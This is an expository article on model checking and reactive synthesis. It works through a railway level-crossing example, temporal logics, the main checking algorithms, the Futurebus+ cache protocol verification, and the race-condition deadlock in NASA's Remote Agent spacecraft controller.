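# Model checking and reactive synthesis for verifying policies that branch

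## Policies that branch and what it means to check every path

Model checking is an algorithmic method for deciding whether every possible run of a system meets a formal requirement. Reactive synthesis starts from the requirement and builds a controller that meets it. Computer scientists developed the two methods for circuits, communication protocols and programs that run without end, and engineers later applied them to spacecraft, robots and aircraft. Some researchers now propose them for policies that AI systems write or learn.

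A policy here means a rule that gives the next action for each situation that may arise. A thermostat follows a very small one. A policy in which every branch ends is a contingent plan, such as "take the ferry; if there is no ferry, drive round by the bridge".

A reviewer can check a plain list of steps by reading it from top to bottom, but a branching policy has no single reading order because what matters at the tenth step depends on what happened in the previous nine. Twenty yes-or-no branch points in sequence give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different paths. Reading them nonstop at one minute each would take about two years, and another branch point would double that.

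A model checker avoids this by visiting states instead of courses. A state records everything about the system that affects what can happen next. Suppose that, in the policy with twenty branch points, each answer to a question leads to its own action, and both actions lead to the same next question. The policy then has 20 questions, 40 actions and one end, which makes 61 states with 80 steps between them. What can happen after the fifteenth question does not depend on the first fourteen answers, so examining each of the 61 states once covers all 1,048,576 courses. This reduction depends on courses merging again. If the state must record every answer, the policy can finish in 1,048,576 different states. This exponential growth, called state-space explosion, is the main practical obstacle to model checking.

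Many policies have no last step. The signalling at a railway junction, for example, should keep working for as long as trains use it. Nobody could list all its possible runs, because each is endless and there are infinitely many, but the signalling can still have only a few states. An endless run through finitely many states must return to a state it has already visited, so a finite diagram with loops can represent every endless run exactly.

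### Systems that are not supposed to halt

The mathematics goes back to a paper on program verification, Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). Pnueli observed that the classical theory of correctness covered only programs that begin, compute something and stop. An operating system is meant to keep running, so it has no final result to judge. Pnueli described such a system by a set of states, a relation that gives the possible successors of each state, and an initial state. Later authors call this a transition system, and call one possible run through it a path. A state may have several successors, which allows the description to include events outside the policy's control. Pnueli noted that the definition also fits programs that direct robots, engineering systems and even biological ones, provided that they change in discrete steps.

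Pnueli's paper was mostly about how a person might construct a proof, though its last section gives a decision procedure for systems with finitely many states. Two pairs independently developed the general method in the early 1980s, Edmund Clarke and E. Allen Emerson in the United States and Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis recount this in their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking* (2009). In *The Birth of Model Checking*, Clarke quotes the argument from his 1981 paper with Emerson that proving a program correct by hand is tedious and takes ingenuity, and that a mechanical check can replace the manual proof when the system has finitely many states.

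*Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008), the standard textbook, compares a model checker to a chess program that works through the possible moves. It also gives a small example of an error that comes from the order of events and can't be found by reading each rule separately. Three processes share a number *x*. One adds 1 if *x* is below 200, one subtracts 1 if *x* is above 0, and one sets *x* to 0 if it equals 200. Each rule, taken alone, seems to keep *x* between 0 and 200. But suppose *x* is 200 and the subtracting process has just checked that *x* is above 0. If the resetting process sets *x* to 0 before the subtraction happens, the subtraction leaves *x* at −1.

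### A level crossing, worked in full

Baier and Katoen also discuss a railway level crossing, and a version that counts time in steps is small enough to check by hand.

The train is far away, near, or on the crossing. A far train may stay far or come near. A near train may stay near or enter the crossing. A train on the crossing may stay there or leave, after which it (or the next train) counts as far. These states and moves make up the environment model, the part of the description that specifies what the world outside the controller can do.

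The gate is up, closing or down. It takes two steps to close, from up to closing and then to down, and one step to rise. The controller's policy is to move the gate one stage towards down while the train is near or on the crossing, and to put the gate up while the train is far. The train and the gate move at the same time in each step, and the controller acts on where the train was at the start of the step. Three positions of the train and three of the gate make nine combinations. The system starts with the train far and the gate up.

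The requirement is that the gate is down whenever a train is on the crossing. A statement of this kind, once somebody has written it in a formal language, is a specification. The checker starts from (far, up), follows every permitted step, and soon finds a path that breaks the specification:

(far, up), (near, up), (on, closing)

The train comes near, the controller reacts at once, and one step later the train is on the crossing while the gate is still closing. A path like this is a counterexample. It gives the engineer the sequence of events that leads to the accident, which is often more useful than knowing only that the design fails. Clarke and colleagues say in the Turing lecture that some people use model checking just for this feature. Baier and Katoen's version has the same fault, and they conclude that the design is correct if and only if the gate takes no longer to close than the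 train takes to arrive.

Suppose the railway moves its sensor further up the line, so that every train spends at least two steps "near" before it can enter the crossing. The model has to record whether the train is in its first "near" step or a later one, so "near" splits into two positions. The train then has four positions and the gate has three, which makes twelve combinations, but the system can reach only six of them.

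| State | Train | Gate | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | far | up | 1, 2 |
| 2 | near, first step | up | 3 |
| 3 | near, later step | closing | 4, 5 |
| 4 | near, later step | down | 4, 5 |
| 5 | on the crossing | down | 5, 6 |
| 6 | far | down | 1, 2 |

The train is on the crossing only in state 5, where the gate is down. All six states are safe, so every path is too, however long. The controller's policy is the same one that failed before, and only the description of the trains has changed. "Every train spends at least two steps near" is an environment assumption, a condition on the outside world that the guarantee depends on. If the railway buys faster trains that violate this assumption, the guarantee no longer holds, even though the controller is the same.

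### Stating requirements about time

Ordinary logic can state that the gate is down. To state that it is always down at certain moments, or that it will rise again, one needs a logic with a notion of order in time. Pnueli took two operators from the philosophical study of tense: G, "from now on, always", and F, "at some time from now on". The language that grew out of this, linear temporal logic or LTL, adds X, "at the next step", and U, "until". In LTL the safety requirement for the crossing is

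G (train on → gate down)

The formula "gate down U train far" means that the gate stays down at every step until the train is far, and that the train is eventually far. An LTL formula describes a single path, and a system satisfies the formula when all of its paths do.

Clarke and Emerson's computation tree logic, CTL, describes the whole tree of futures that branches out from a state. It puts a quantifier in front of every temporal operator, either A ("on all paths from here") or E ("on at least one path from here"). At the crossing, AG EF (gate up) means that from every state the system can reach, some continuation raises the gate. The table shows that this is true. From state 4, the train may enter, then leave, and then the gate rises. AG AF (gate up) is the stronger claim that from every reachable state all continuations raise the gate, which is false.

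LTL and CTL can each express requirements that the other cannot. No LTL formula can express AG EF (gate up), because LTL cannot require that a continuation merely be possible. CTL cannot express the LTL requirement FG *p*, "from some time on, *p* always holds". Researchers have long debated which of the two suits program verification better. In their lecture, Clarke and colleagues describe LTL as simpler, and branching time as more expressive but conceptually harder.

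Most requirements that engineers write are either safety properties or liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. A path that violates one does so at a definite moment, and nothing afterwards can repair it, which is why the three-state counterexample above is complete. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite stretch of a path can show that it has been violated, because the good thing might still happen later, so a counterexample has to be endless. In a finite system, it can take the form of a few opening steps followed by a loop.

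The crossing needs a liveness property as well as the safety property, since a gate that stays down for ever satisfies the safety property. The natural choice is AG (gate down → AF gate up), which requires that whenever the gate is down, it eventually rises. This property fails in the six-state model. The counterexample runs through states 1, 2, 3 and 5 and then stays in state 5 for ever, which means a train stops on the crossing and never leaves. The failure comes from the environment model rather than the controller, because the model permits a train to stay where it is at any step, and therefore at every step.

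The usual remedy is a fairness condition, which excludes infinite paths on which an event that should keep recurring eventually stops. Here the condition is that the train is far away infinitely often, so no train stays near or on the crossing forever. The gate rises again on every remaining path. Pnueli needed a condition of this type for programs that share a computer, which required the scheduler not to postpone any program indefinitely.

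An early experiment shows how much a result can depend on fairness conditions. In *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, Clarke, Emerson and Sistla checked the alternating bit protocol, a scheme for sending messages over a line that may lose or garble them. Sender, receiver and line together had 251 states. The specification consisted of three formulas, which required that sending and receiving alternate and that each message arrive as sent. Without fairness conditions, the checker returned "false" for all three, because the model contained endless paths on which the line spoils the same message at every attempt. With conditions that ruled out such paths, it returned "true" for all three, which established that the protocol works on a line that does not fail forever.

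Fairness conditions of this sort are easy to accept, since few people worry that a train will stand still forever. They also guarantee rather little, because a gate that stays down for a century and then rises satisfies the liveness property. If the railway wants the gate up within ten steps of the train's leaving, it has to specify that limit. The requirement then becomes a safety property, which a finite path can violate.

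### How the algorithms work

For CTL, the checker starts with the smallest parts of the formula and works up to the whole. It first marks every state in which "gate down" holds, then uses those marks to evaluate the next larger part, and so on. Parts that concern only the present or next state are simple to check, but those with F, G or U can concern states any number of steps ahead, so the checker repeats one operation until the result stops changing.

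An accident at the crossing is a state in which a train is on the crossing and the gate is not down. The safety property holds if no path from the initial state leads to an accident, that is, if the initial state does not satisfy EF (accident). The set of states that satisfy EF (accident) solves an equation: a state is in the set exactly when it is an accident or at least one of its successors is in the set. The algorithm finds the smallest set that solves this equation.

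1. Start with the accident states themselves.
2. Add every state that has at least one successor already in the set.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing.

In the first, nine-state model, the set starts with (on, up) and (on, closing). The next round adds (near, up), which can step to (on, closing). The round after that adds the three states with a far train, including the initial state, so the requirement fails, and reading the rounds backwards gives the counterexample. In the twelve-state model, the set starts with the same two combinations. The next round adds only the state with the train in a later near step and the gate still up, which the system can never reach, and the round after that adds nothing. The initial state stays outside the set, so the requirement holds. A set that a round leaves unchanged is called a fixed point. The procedure must end because every round but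 the last adds a state, and there are only finitely many states.

To check "inevitably" rather than "possibly", the algorithm adds a state only when all of its successors, not just some, are already in the set. For AF (gate up), it starts with the reachable states where the gate is up, states 1 and 2, and adds state 6, whose successors are 1 and 2. It then stops, because states 4 and 5 each have themselves as a successor and state 3 leads only to those two. The gate is down in state 5 and may never rise from there, which is the liveness failure described above.

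CTL cannot express that something must eventually hold on all fair paths, so Clarke and colleagues built the fairness condition into the search. To decide whether there is a fair path on which the gate never rises, the search deletes every state in which the gate is up. It then looks among the remaining states for a group that the system can cycle through forever and that contains, for each fairness condition, a state that meets it. At the crossing, states 3 to 6 remain. The system can cycle forever only by staying in state 4 or staying in state 5, and the train is not far in either. The train is far in state 6, but every step out of that state raises the gate. The gate therefore eventually rises on every fair path, so the liveness property holds under the fairness condition. Pnueli's 1977 decision procedure had already combined these two steps, deleting the states where the wanted event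 occurs and splitting the rest into groups that loop.

LTL needs a different algorithm because its formulas concern whole paths, and the checker cannot always settle them by marking states for one part of the formula at a time. Vardi and Wolper (1986) gave the approach that became standard in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification*. It relies on converting each LTL formula into a finite automaton that accepts exactly the paths on which the formula holds. Since the paths are endless, acceptance cannot depend on where the automaton stops. Vardi, in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*, pictures a green light that is on whenever the automaton is in an accepting state. The automaton accepts a path if it has a run on that path in which the light comes on infinitely many times. Such automata are called Büchi automata, after the logician.

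For the crossing's liveness property, G (gate down → F gate up), the check runs like this.

1. Negate the formula. The negation means that at some time the gate is down and from then on never goes up.
2. Build an automaton for the negation. It needs two states, which one may call "waiting" and "watching". From "waiting" it may stay where it is at any step, and may also move to "watching" at a step when the gate is down. In "watching" the light is on, and the automaton can continue only while the gate is not up.
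3. Pair each state of the model with each state of the automaton, which gives 6 × 2 = 12 pairs, and keep the steps that both allow.
4. Search the pairs for a loop that the system can reach from the start and that passes through "watching". If there is one, it is a counterexample. If there is none, no path of the model satisfies the negation, and so every path satisfies the original formula.

The search finds the pair (state 5, watching), which loops on itself. This loop represents a train that never leaves the crossing. LTL can include the fairness condition in the formula, as "if the train is far infinitely often, then whenever the gate is down it eventually rises". A counterexample would now need a loop that stays in "watching" and includes a state where the train is far, and no such loop exists.

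The two algorithms differ in running time. Clarke and colleagues proved that their CTL algorithm takes time proportional to the formula's length times the model's size, which is the number of states plus the number of steps between them. The six-state crossing has size 6 + 11 = 17. The 1981 method was slower, since its time grew with the square of the model's size. The CTL program of Clarke and colleagues handled systems of several hundred states in seconds, and in 1986 they thought the technique suitable for up to a few thousand. LTL checking also takes time proportional to the model's size, but the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, so the time can grow exponentially with the formula's length. In 1986 Clarke, Emerson and Sistla took this as a reason to prefer CTL. By the time of the Turing lecture, Emerson thought the exponential factor might be tolerable, because formulas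 are usually short and models very large.

### What the verdict covers

A positive verdict from a model checker always has the same three parts: this policy, combined with this model of the environment, satisfies this specification. In symbols,

(policy ∥ environment model) ⊨ specification

where ∥ joins the two into one transition system and ⊨ means "satisfies". Fairness conditions and other assumptions belong to the environment model. Within these terms the verdict is as strong as a mathematical proof, apart from the chance of a fault in the checking program itself, which Baier and Katoen list among the method's weaknesses. Testing a thousand simulated trains would give no comparable assurance, because the one dangerous order of events may not be among the thousand.

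A check can be sound even when the specification is wrong. A controller that never raises the gate meets the safety requirement, and a checker given only this requirement will pass it. Writing requirements formally exposes some of their defects. Baier and Katoen report that when engineers formalised the requirements for part of a telephone protocol, 55 per cent of the original informal ones turned out to be inconsistent. They also distinguish verification from validation. Verification establishes that the design meets the stated requirements. Validation establishes that the formal model and requirements match what people had in mind, and no algorithm does this for them.

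Modeling the environment is the harder problem. Any such result is, in Baier and Katoen's words, "only as good as the model of the system". In his part of the Turing lecture, Sifakis asks that a model be faithful, meaning that whatever holds in the model also holds in the real system. He considered this fairly straightforward for hardware, since a program can generate an exact model from the circuit description. It was more difficult for software, and in 2009 nobody knew how to build faithful models of combined hardware and software at the level of detail usual for hardware alone. These cases don't include environments with weather, road users or people with purposes of their own.

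At the level crossing, each of the twelve combinations describes the train's location and the state of the gate. The model does not include a car stalled on the track, so the verdict does not cover that case, and a train could hit the car even though the checker's proof is correct.

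## The Futurebus+ cache protocol and the growth of the state space

The model of the level crossing left out stalled cars and plenty of other things. A model of a computer bus has fewer gaps, because a written standard fixes how every device on the bus must behave. Futurebus+, which the engineering association IEEE published as standard 896.1-1991, specified the shared connection between processors and memory in high-performance computers. Its committee wanted a public design that any manufacturer could build with any processor.

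Each processor in such a computer keeps copies of recently used data in its own small, fast memory, called a cache. If two caches hold the same block of data (a "cache line") and one processor changes its copy, the other processor is left working with an outdated value, even though no part has broken. A cache-coherence protocol is a set of rules that prevents this. In Futurebus+, every cache watches all the traffic on its bus and updates the status of its own copies in response. Each cache therefore follows a policy that branches on what the other caches do. Large machines have several buses joined by bridges, and a bridge acts as a proxy for the processors on the far side.

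Work on the protocol began in 1988, and every early attempt to validate it was informal, according to Clarke, Wing and colleagues' survey *Formal Methods* (1996). In 1992 Clarke and his students at Carnegie Mellon University modeled the protocol in the input language of the model checker SMV. *Symbolic techniques for formally verifying industrial systems* (Campos, Clarke and Minea, 1997) describes the model, in which yes-or-no variables represent the bus lines and control signals, and a rule taken from the standard determines the value of each signal. Each step of the model is a complete bus transaction, so the model leaves out the exchange of signals within a transaction.

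The specification had four parts. In the formulas, a line is "writable" for a cache that has the only valid copy, and "readable" for a cache that has a valid copy, whether or not other valid copies exist.

1. If one cache has the only valid copy of a line, no other cache has a valid copy. For every pair of caches, AG (p1 writable → not p2 readable).
2. Two caches with valid copies agree on the data. AG (p1 readable and p2 readable → p1 data = p2 data).
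3. Whenever main memory is up to date, every valid copy agrees with it.
4. A cache can always still obtain read access and write access. AG EF (p readable) and AG EF (p writable).

The fourth part has the same form as AG EF (gate up) at the level crossing, which LTL cannot express.

SMV returned several previously unknown counterexamples. In one, a processor held a line as "shared unmodified" while another held the same line as "exclusive modified", so the first could keep reading a value that the second was free to change. Another showed that the protocol could deadlock, leaving it unable to proceed, in a machine with several buses. Clarke (1994), in *Automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, thought this was the first time that formal methods had found nontrivial errors in an IEEE standard. Clarke also expected the model to be useful to the committee and to hardware designers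 because it was short and, unlike parts of the standard's text, unambiguous.

The largest configuration the group checked had three buses, eight processors and more than 10³⁰ states. Proving a property for eight processors does not prove it for nine, so covering every size requires a further argument. The textbook *Model Checking*, by Clarke and colleagues, returns to Futurebus+ in its chapter on infinite families of systems.

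### State-space explosion

A program that examined a billion states per second would need about 30 trillion years to go through 10³⁰ of them. The level crossing, which has six reachable states, shows how numbers of this size arise. Two independent crossings have 6 × 6 = 36 joint states, because each state of one can occur with each state of the other. Five crossings have 7,776, which would already have been difficult for the checkers of 1986, with their limit of a few thousand states. Ten crossings have 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176, and an eleventh brings the total to 362,797,056. The steps between states multiply faster, from 11 for one crossing to 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, for ten.

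An engineer would check independent crossings one at a time. Caches are harder to check separately because each reacts to the others, and the errors in Futurebus+ were in those reactions.

### Binary decision diagrams

Early model checkers kept the states in a list or table. In *Symbolic Model Checking: 10²⁰ States and Beyond* (1992), Burch, Clarke and colleagues replaced the list with a formula. If *a* and *b* are two of the yes-or-no variables that make up a state, the formula "*a* or *b*" stands for all the states in which at least one of them is true, however many other variables there are. The method is useful only if the formulas stay small and the computer can work with them quickly. Burch and colleagues represented the formulas as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), a data structure that Randal Bryant had described in 1986.

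Campos and colleagues illustrate it with the formula (*a* and *b*) or (*c* and *d*). A full decision tree that tests *a*, then *b*, *c* and *d* has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 decision nodes and 16 leaves, each marked 0 (false) or 1 (true). Merging identical subtrees and removing every node whose two branches lead to the same place leaves four decision nodes.

| Question | If the answer is 0, go to | If the answer is 1, go to |
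|---|---|---|
| *a*? | *c*? | *b*? |
| *b*? | *c*? | result 1 |
| *c*? | result 0 | *d*? |
| *d*? | result 0 | result 1 |

If *a* and *b* are not both true, it doesn't matter which is false, so all those branches lead to the same question about *c*. The saving grows with the formula. With ten such pairs instead of two, there are 20 variables and 1,048,576 combinations of values. Of these, 989,527 satisfy the formula, and the diagram that represents them has 20 questions.

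The size of the diagram depends heavily on the order of the questions. If the first members of all ten pairs come before any of the second members, the diagram has to record all ten answers, and it needs 2,046 questions. With twenty pairs, that order needs more than two million questions, while keeping the members of each pair together needs 40. For some formulas no order helps. Bryant later proved that the diagram for the middle digit of the product of two binary numbers is exponentially large in every order.

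Model checking with BDDs uses the backward search described for the level crossing, but handles whole sets of states at once. A second copy of the variables represents the next state, and one formula over both copies represents all the permitted steps. To find every state that can step into a given set, the checker uses "and" to join the formula for the steps with the formula for the set, written in next-state variables. It then removes the next-state variables one by one. To remove a variable, it joins two versions of the formula with "or", one with the variable set to 0 and the other with it set to 1. Removing *a* from the example leaves "*b* or (*c* and *d*)", which is true exactly when some value of *a* makes the original true. Bryant showed that for a fixed order of variables each formula has only one diagram, so the search has reached its fixed point when the diagram stops changing.

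Clarke reports that refinements took the method from 10²⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ states within a few years. After adding abstraction, the group verified an arithmetic circuit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ states. Most of that number comes from the circuit's 64 registers of 64 bits each, which alone can hold 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 10¹²³³, different contents. So the number of states is a poor measure of difficulty. Campos and colleagues also modelled the PCI bus, which connected the parts of most Pentium computers of the time. The model had 10¹⁸ possible states and 10⁷ reachable ones, but the diagram for its steps had fewer than 10,000 nodes, and the check took minutes.

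The PCI study also measured waiting times, which liveness properties do not limit. Campos and colleagues counted the rounds of the search to compute the longest possible wait between a request for the bus and the grant. They found that two devices could wait about twice as long as the others under a "round-robin" rule meant to treat all devices equally. These two shared an input to the circuit that chose which device went next, so they competed twice. The researchers could obtain a limit only by assuming that a single transfer carries at most 16 cache lines and that devices cancel transfers a bounded number of times.

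### Bounded model checking, abstraction refinement and IC3

Later methods rely on SAT solvers, programs that look for values of yes-or-no variables that make a formula true. In bounded model checking, which Armin Biere and colleagues introduced in 1999, the checker picks a length *k* and writes a formula that is true exactly when the model has a counterexample of at most *k* steps:

initial(s₀) and step(s₀, s₁) and … and step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) and (bad(s₀) or … or bad(sₖ))

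For the first, faulty design of the crossing, the solver finds nothing at *k* = 1 and detects the accident at *k* = 2. For the repaired design it finds nothing at any *k*, but each such answer excludes only accidents within *k* steps. The answer amounts to a proof once *k* steps are enough to reach every reachable state, which at the crossing means *k* = 4. Other systems can need a far larger *k*. A 30-bit counter that starts at zero and fails at its highest value takes 1,073,741,823 steps to fail. A step-by-step search with BDDs needs as many rounds, even though each diagram is small.

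Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement starts from a deliberately crude model and adds detail only where a check fails for want of it. It runs as a loop:

1. Group the states, and let one group step to another whenever any member of the first can step to any member of the second.
2. Check the grouped model. If the property holds there, stop, because it holds in the full model too.
3. If the check gives a counterexample, try to replay it in the full model. If it works there, report it.
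4. If it does not work, split a group at the point where the replay fails, and return to the second step.

Suppose the first grouping for the repaired crossing ignores whether a near train is in its first "near" step or a later one. This produces the old nine-state model, in which the accident is possible. Replaying the accident in the full model fails because a train that has just come near cannot enter the crossing yet. Splitting "near" into first and later steps removes the false counterexample, and the second check succeeds.

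Stopping at the second step is sound only if every path of the full model has a matching path in the grouped one, so grouping may add behaviour but must never remove any. The property being checked must also be one that has to hold on every path. The fourth Futurebus+ requirement, that it always remains possible for a cache to obtain access, is not of this kind, because the grouping might have added the path on which the cache obtains access.

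Aaron Bradley's IC3, published in 2011 and also known as property-directed reachability, looks for an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains the initial state, contains no bad state, and has no step leading out of it. Any such set proves safety, since a path that starts inside can never leave. IC3 uses a SAT solver to check many small formulas about single steps, rather than one large formula about a long path. It keeps a series of sets, each of which includes every state reachable within a certain number of steps. When it finds a state in one of these sets that could lead to a bad state, it checks whether any state in the previous set leads there. If none does, it excludes the state, together with as many similar ones as the solver can rule out at the same time. The search ends in a proof when two neighbouring sets become equal.

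At the repaired crossing, IC3 only has to exclude the two accident states and the one state that the backward search added. Nine of the twelve combinations remain, and no step leads out of those nine. The system can reach only six of them, but the invariant can include the other three because they can't lead to an accident either. An invariant that is larger than the set of reachable states can be much simpler to describe, which accounts for much of IC3's success.

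### Why hardware suits these methods

Each of these methods is still impractical on some inputs. Deciding whether a circuit can reach a bad state is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve all such problems quickly. Diagrams can grow exponentially, refinement can keep splitting groups until it has rebuilt the full model, and IC3 may have to exclude bad states almost one at a time.

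Circuits designed to be understood tend to avoid these extremes. Their memory has a fixed size. They repeat the same part many times, as Futurebus+ repeats its caches, and most parts connect to only a few neighbours, so a good variable order can keep related bits together. In 1996 a team at Bell Labs offered to check a nearly finished communications circuit in which nobody expected to find errors. *Formal Methods* reports that within five hours the team had specified six properties and verified five. The sixth failed because of an error that many hours of simulation had missed.

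In principle the same methods apply to software, because every program on a digital computer is a finite-state system, although the number of states can be staggering (Clarke and Kurshan 1996). But large programs have less repetition to exploit, because their data structures grow and change shape as they run, and they do arithmetic on numbers from distant parts of the code. Regularity matters even in designs of moderate size. Civil engineers in North Carolina modelled a controller that protects buildings against earthquakes, and their tool could not analyse its roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ states directly, although the Futurebus+ model had far more. The comparison is loose because the two projects used different tools. After automatically merging states that behaved alike, the engineers found a wrong timer setting that could have made the shaking worse.

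### Competitions and certificates

Developers compare their checkers at the Hardware Model Checking Competition, which began in 2007. In 2024, rIC3, a checker built around IC3, won two gold medals, while another entrant, SuperCAR, gave inconsistent verdicts in some cases (HWMCC, 2024). Such faults are one reason to ask for evidence along with a verdict. Froleyks, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introducing certificates to the hardware model checking competition* that certificates became mandatory in 2024, both for properties that pass and for those that fail. The certificate for a failed property is the counterexample. For a safety property that holds, it can be an inductive invariant, which a separate program can check without repeating the search.

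Eight checkers produced certificates that year, and confirming them took little extra time. The organisers' report, *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (2025), also states that rIC3 outperformed the previous leader, ABC, which did not produce certificates. The thirteenth edition, in October 2025, had three tracks for safety properties and one for liveness, which the organisers brought back after a gap (HWMCC, 2025).

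A certificate is easier to check than to find, so an unreliable method can be used to find it. *Neural Model Checking* (2024), by Mirco Giacobbe, Daniel Kroening and colleagues, uses neural networks to find certificates for liveness properties of hardware. A proof of liveness can be a ranking function, which assigns each state a number that falls with every step until the wanted event occurs and cannot fall forever. In the policy with twenty branch points, the number of questions left is a ranking function, so we can prove that the policy ends without listing its courses. The right function is rarely so obvious for a real circuit, so Giacobbe and colleagues train a small network on sample runs until its output falls as required, then use a solver to check the condition for every state of the model. In 2025 they extended the method to safety properties, with networks that also represent inductive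 invariants. The solver rejects a network that has learned the wrong function, so a training error can make an attempt fail but cannot produce a false proof.

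## Model checking NASA's Remote Agent spacecraft controller

In the 1990s, engineers who wanted to model-check software rather than circuits usually had to write the model by hand. NASA did this for Remote Agent, an AI system that controlled the spacecraft Deep Space 1 for parts of one week in May 1999. This was the first operational use of AI in space flight.

Ground staff normally write a spacecraft's commands in advance and specify when each should run. Remote Agent's operators instead gave it goals for a period, and its three programs worked out how to achieve them. The planner turned the goals and the spacecraft's current state into a plan, which listed activities and the constraints between them. The executive broke each activity into commands, sent them and monitored the results. If a task failed, the executive tried another method or requested a repair. If neither worked, it abandoned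 the plan, put the spacecraft into a safe state and requested a new plan. The third program, Livingstone, used sensor readings to infer which components had failed and recommended repairs. The executive therefore followed a policy with many branches while running several tasks at once.

*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (1999), by Nayak, Bernard and others who built Remote Agent, describes how they tested it. On one of the testbeds closest to the real spacecraft, they could run only ten tests in four weeks. They ran most tests on cheaper simulators, where they found and fixed more than 800 bugs in six months. As a last safeguard, a single command from the ground or the spacecraft's own fault protection could switch Remote Agent off.

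### The 1997 study

Two years before the flight, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center spent April and May checking part of the executive with the model checker SPIN. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe the work in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (2000). SPIN takes a model written in PROMELA, a language in which processes run side by side and share variables or exchange messages, and checks LTL formulas by the automaton method. SMV, the checker used on Futurebus+, works on whole sets of states, but SPIN visits states one at a time and builds each only when the search reaches it. It can therefore report an error before building the rest of the model.

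The group chose the part of the executive that stops tasks from interfering with one another. One task may need a camera on while another needs it off, so each task first enters the property it needs in a lock table. A database records which properties hold on the spacecraft. If a locked property stops holding, a background process called the daemon has to detect the mismatch and interrupt the tasks that depend on that property. The daemon sleeps until the table or the database changes.

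This part came to about 3,000 lines of LISP, which the group reduced by hand to a 500-line PROMELA model. They kept the operations on the lock table, left out most other details, and included only a few tasks and properties. They relied on judgement for these choices and did not prove that the smaller model preserved every error. Finding no errors in the model would therefore have been weak evidence that the LISP code was correct. Finding an error was more useful, because the group could then look for it in the code.

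They checked two requirements:

1. A task releases all its locks before it terminates.
2. If a locked property breaks, every task that relies on it eventually terminates, either by itself or because the daemon aborts it. In LTL, G (property broken → F tasks informed).

SPIN explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states in each version of the model, and no run took more than 20 seconds. The work uncovered five errors, all of which were also in the LISP code. One violated the first requirement, three violated the second, and the fifth only made the program execute some code twice. The programmers of Remote Agent thought they would probably not have found these errors otherwise. Modelling was done by hand and took about 12 person-weeks, while checking took about one week.

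The programmers had made sure that an interrupted task would still release its locks, but they had not protected the releasing code itself from interruption. If the daemon interrupted a task that had begun to release a lock, the task ended with the lock still in place, which violated the first requirement.

### Partial-order reduction

Much of such a model's state space comes from the different orders in which processes can take their steps. Suppose two tasks each take ten steps that affect only their own variables. The steps can interleave in 184,756 orders, which together pass through 11 × 11 = 121 states. All these orders end in the same state, so if the specification doesn't mention those variables, the checker needs to follow only one order, which passes through 21 states. For five such tasks, this reduces the number of states from 161,051 to 51.

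Partial-order reduction exploits this. Holzmann and Peled presented the version they built into SPIN in *An Improvement in Formal Verification* (1994). They call two steps independent in a state if both are possible there, neither prevents the other, and both orders lead to the same state. Sending messages to two different queues usually meets this definition, but sending two messages to the same queue does not, because the first may fill the queue and the receiver can tell which came first.

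Before the search starts, SPIN marks the steps that are independent of everything other processes do and that cannot change the truth of any statement in the specification. When the search reaches a state where some process has only marked steps available, SPIN follows that process and postpones the others, unless one of those steps leads back to a state on the current path. Without this exception, a process that runs in a loop could postpone the others forever, and the search would miss their errors. The specification may not use the operator X ("at the next step"), because postponing processes changes how many steps separate two events.

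Holzmann and Peled measured the effect on several models.

| Model | States without reduction | States with reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone switch | 3,918,286 | 391,534 |
| File transfer protocol | 417,321 | 53,244 |
| Cache-coherence protocol | 91,920 | 16,279 |
| Election of a leader among five processes | 45,885 | 79 |
| Artificial worst case, with only shared variables | 100,001 | 100,001 |

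### The missed event

One of the errors that violated the second requirement mattered most later. The daemon's programmers had foreseen that an event might arrive while the daemon was busy, so they gave each kind of event a counter. Before going to sleep, the daemon compared the counters with the total it had last recorded. If they differed, it went round its loop again. SPIN returned a counterexample in which this precaution fails:

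1. The daemon checks the lock table against the database and finds no mismatch.
2. It tests the counters, finds no new events, and is now committed to going to sleep.
3. Before it does so, a locked property breaks. The database changes, its counter goes up, and the program sends a wake-up signal. The daemon is not asleep yet, so the signal has no effect.
4. The daemon goes to sleep. The tasks that depend on the broken property carry on, and the daemon stays asleep unless another event wakes it.

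Each line of the daemon's code is reasonable, and the error appears only if the event arrives between the test and the wait. Partial-order reduction cannot remove this path because the test and the event's arrival are not independent, since the test has a different result if the event comes first. The group fixed the error by putting the test and the wait inside a critical section, which is code during which no other task can run.

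### The deadlock in flight

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on 17 May 1999. At about seven the next morning, the operators noticed that it had not ordered the ion engine to stop as planned. The executive was stuck, although the spacecraft was healthy. The team used the executive's low-level commands to find out what its tasks were waiting for, then ended the run with about 70 per cent of the test objectives complete.

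By late afternoon they had the cause. Two tasks in the executive took turns, each waiting for an event that the other produced. The first task checked its event counter and found nothing new, but the event arrived just before it began to wait, so it missed the event. The second task could not continue until the first one signalled, so each waited for the other indefinitely. Havelund and colleagues call the error "exactly isomorphic" to the one that SPIN had found in the daemon. It was in a different part of the executive, written after the 1997 study ended. That study was in any case meant to try out the method, and the group had neither the task nor the resources to check the whole executive.

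More than 300 hours of system-level testing had missed the deadlock. The two tasks had raced thousands of times on the ground without hitting the bad timing. Testers did not control the order in which tasks ran, and that order depends on details such as what else the computer is doing, so a repeated test may keep producing the same harmless orders. Even if the timing were random and the bad order came up once in 10,000 races, 3,000 races would miss it about 74 per cent of the time. A model checker checks every order that could matter, however unlikely.

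The team wrote a correction, but the Deep Space 1 project decided not to send it because there had been too little time to test it and the deadlock seemed very unlikely to recur. A new six-hour run on the Friday, with the faulty code still in place, completed the remaining objectives. The project had become wary of corrections well before the flight. Programmers had proposed 66 changes to the team's review board, which rejected 18 because each change required another round of testing and the schedule had little room for it.

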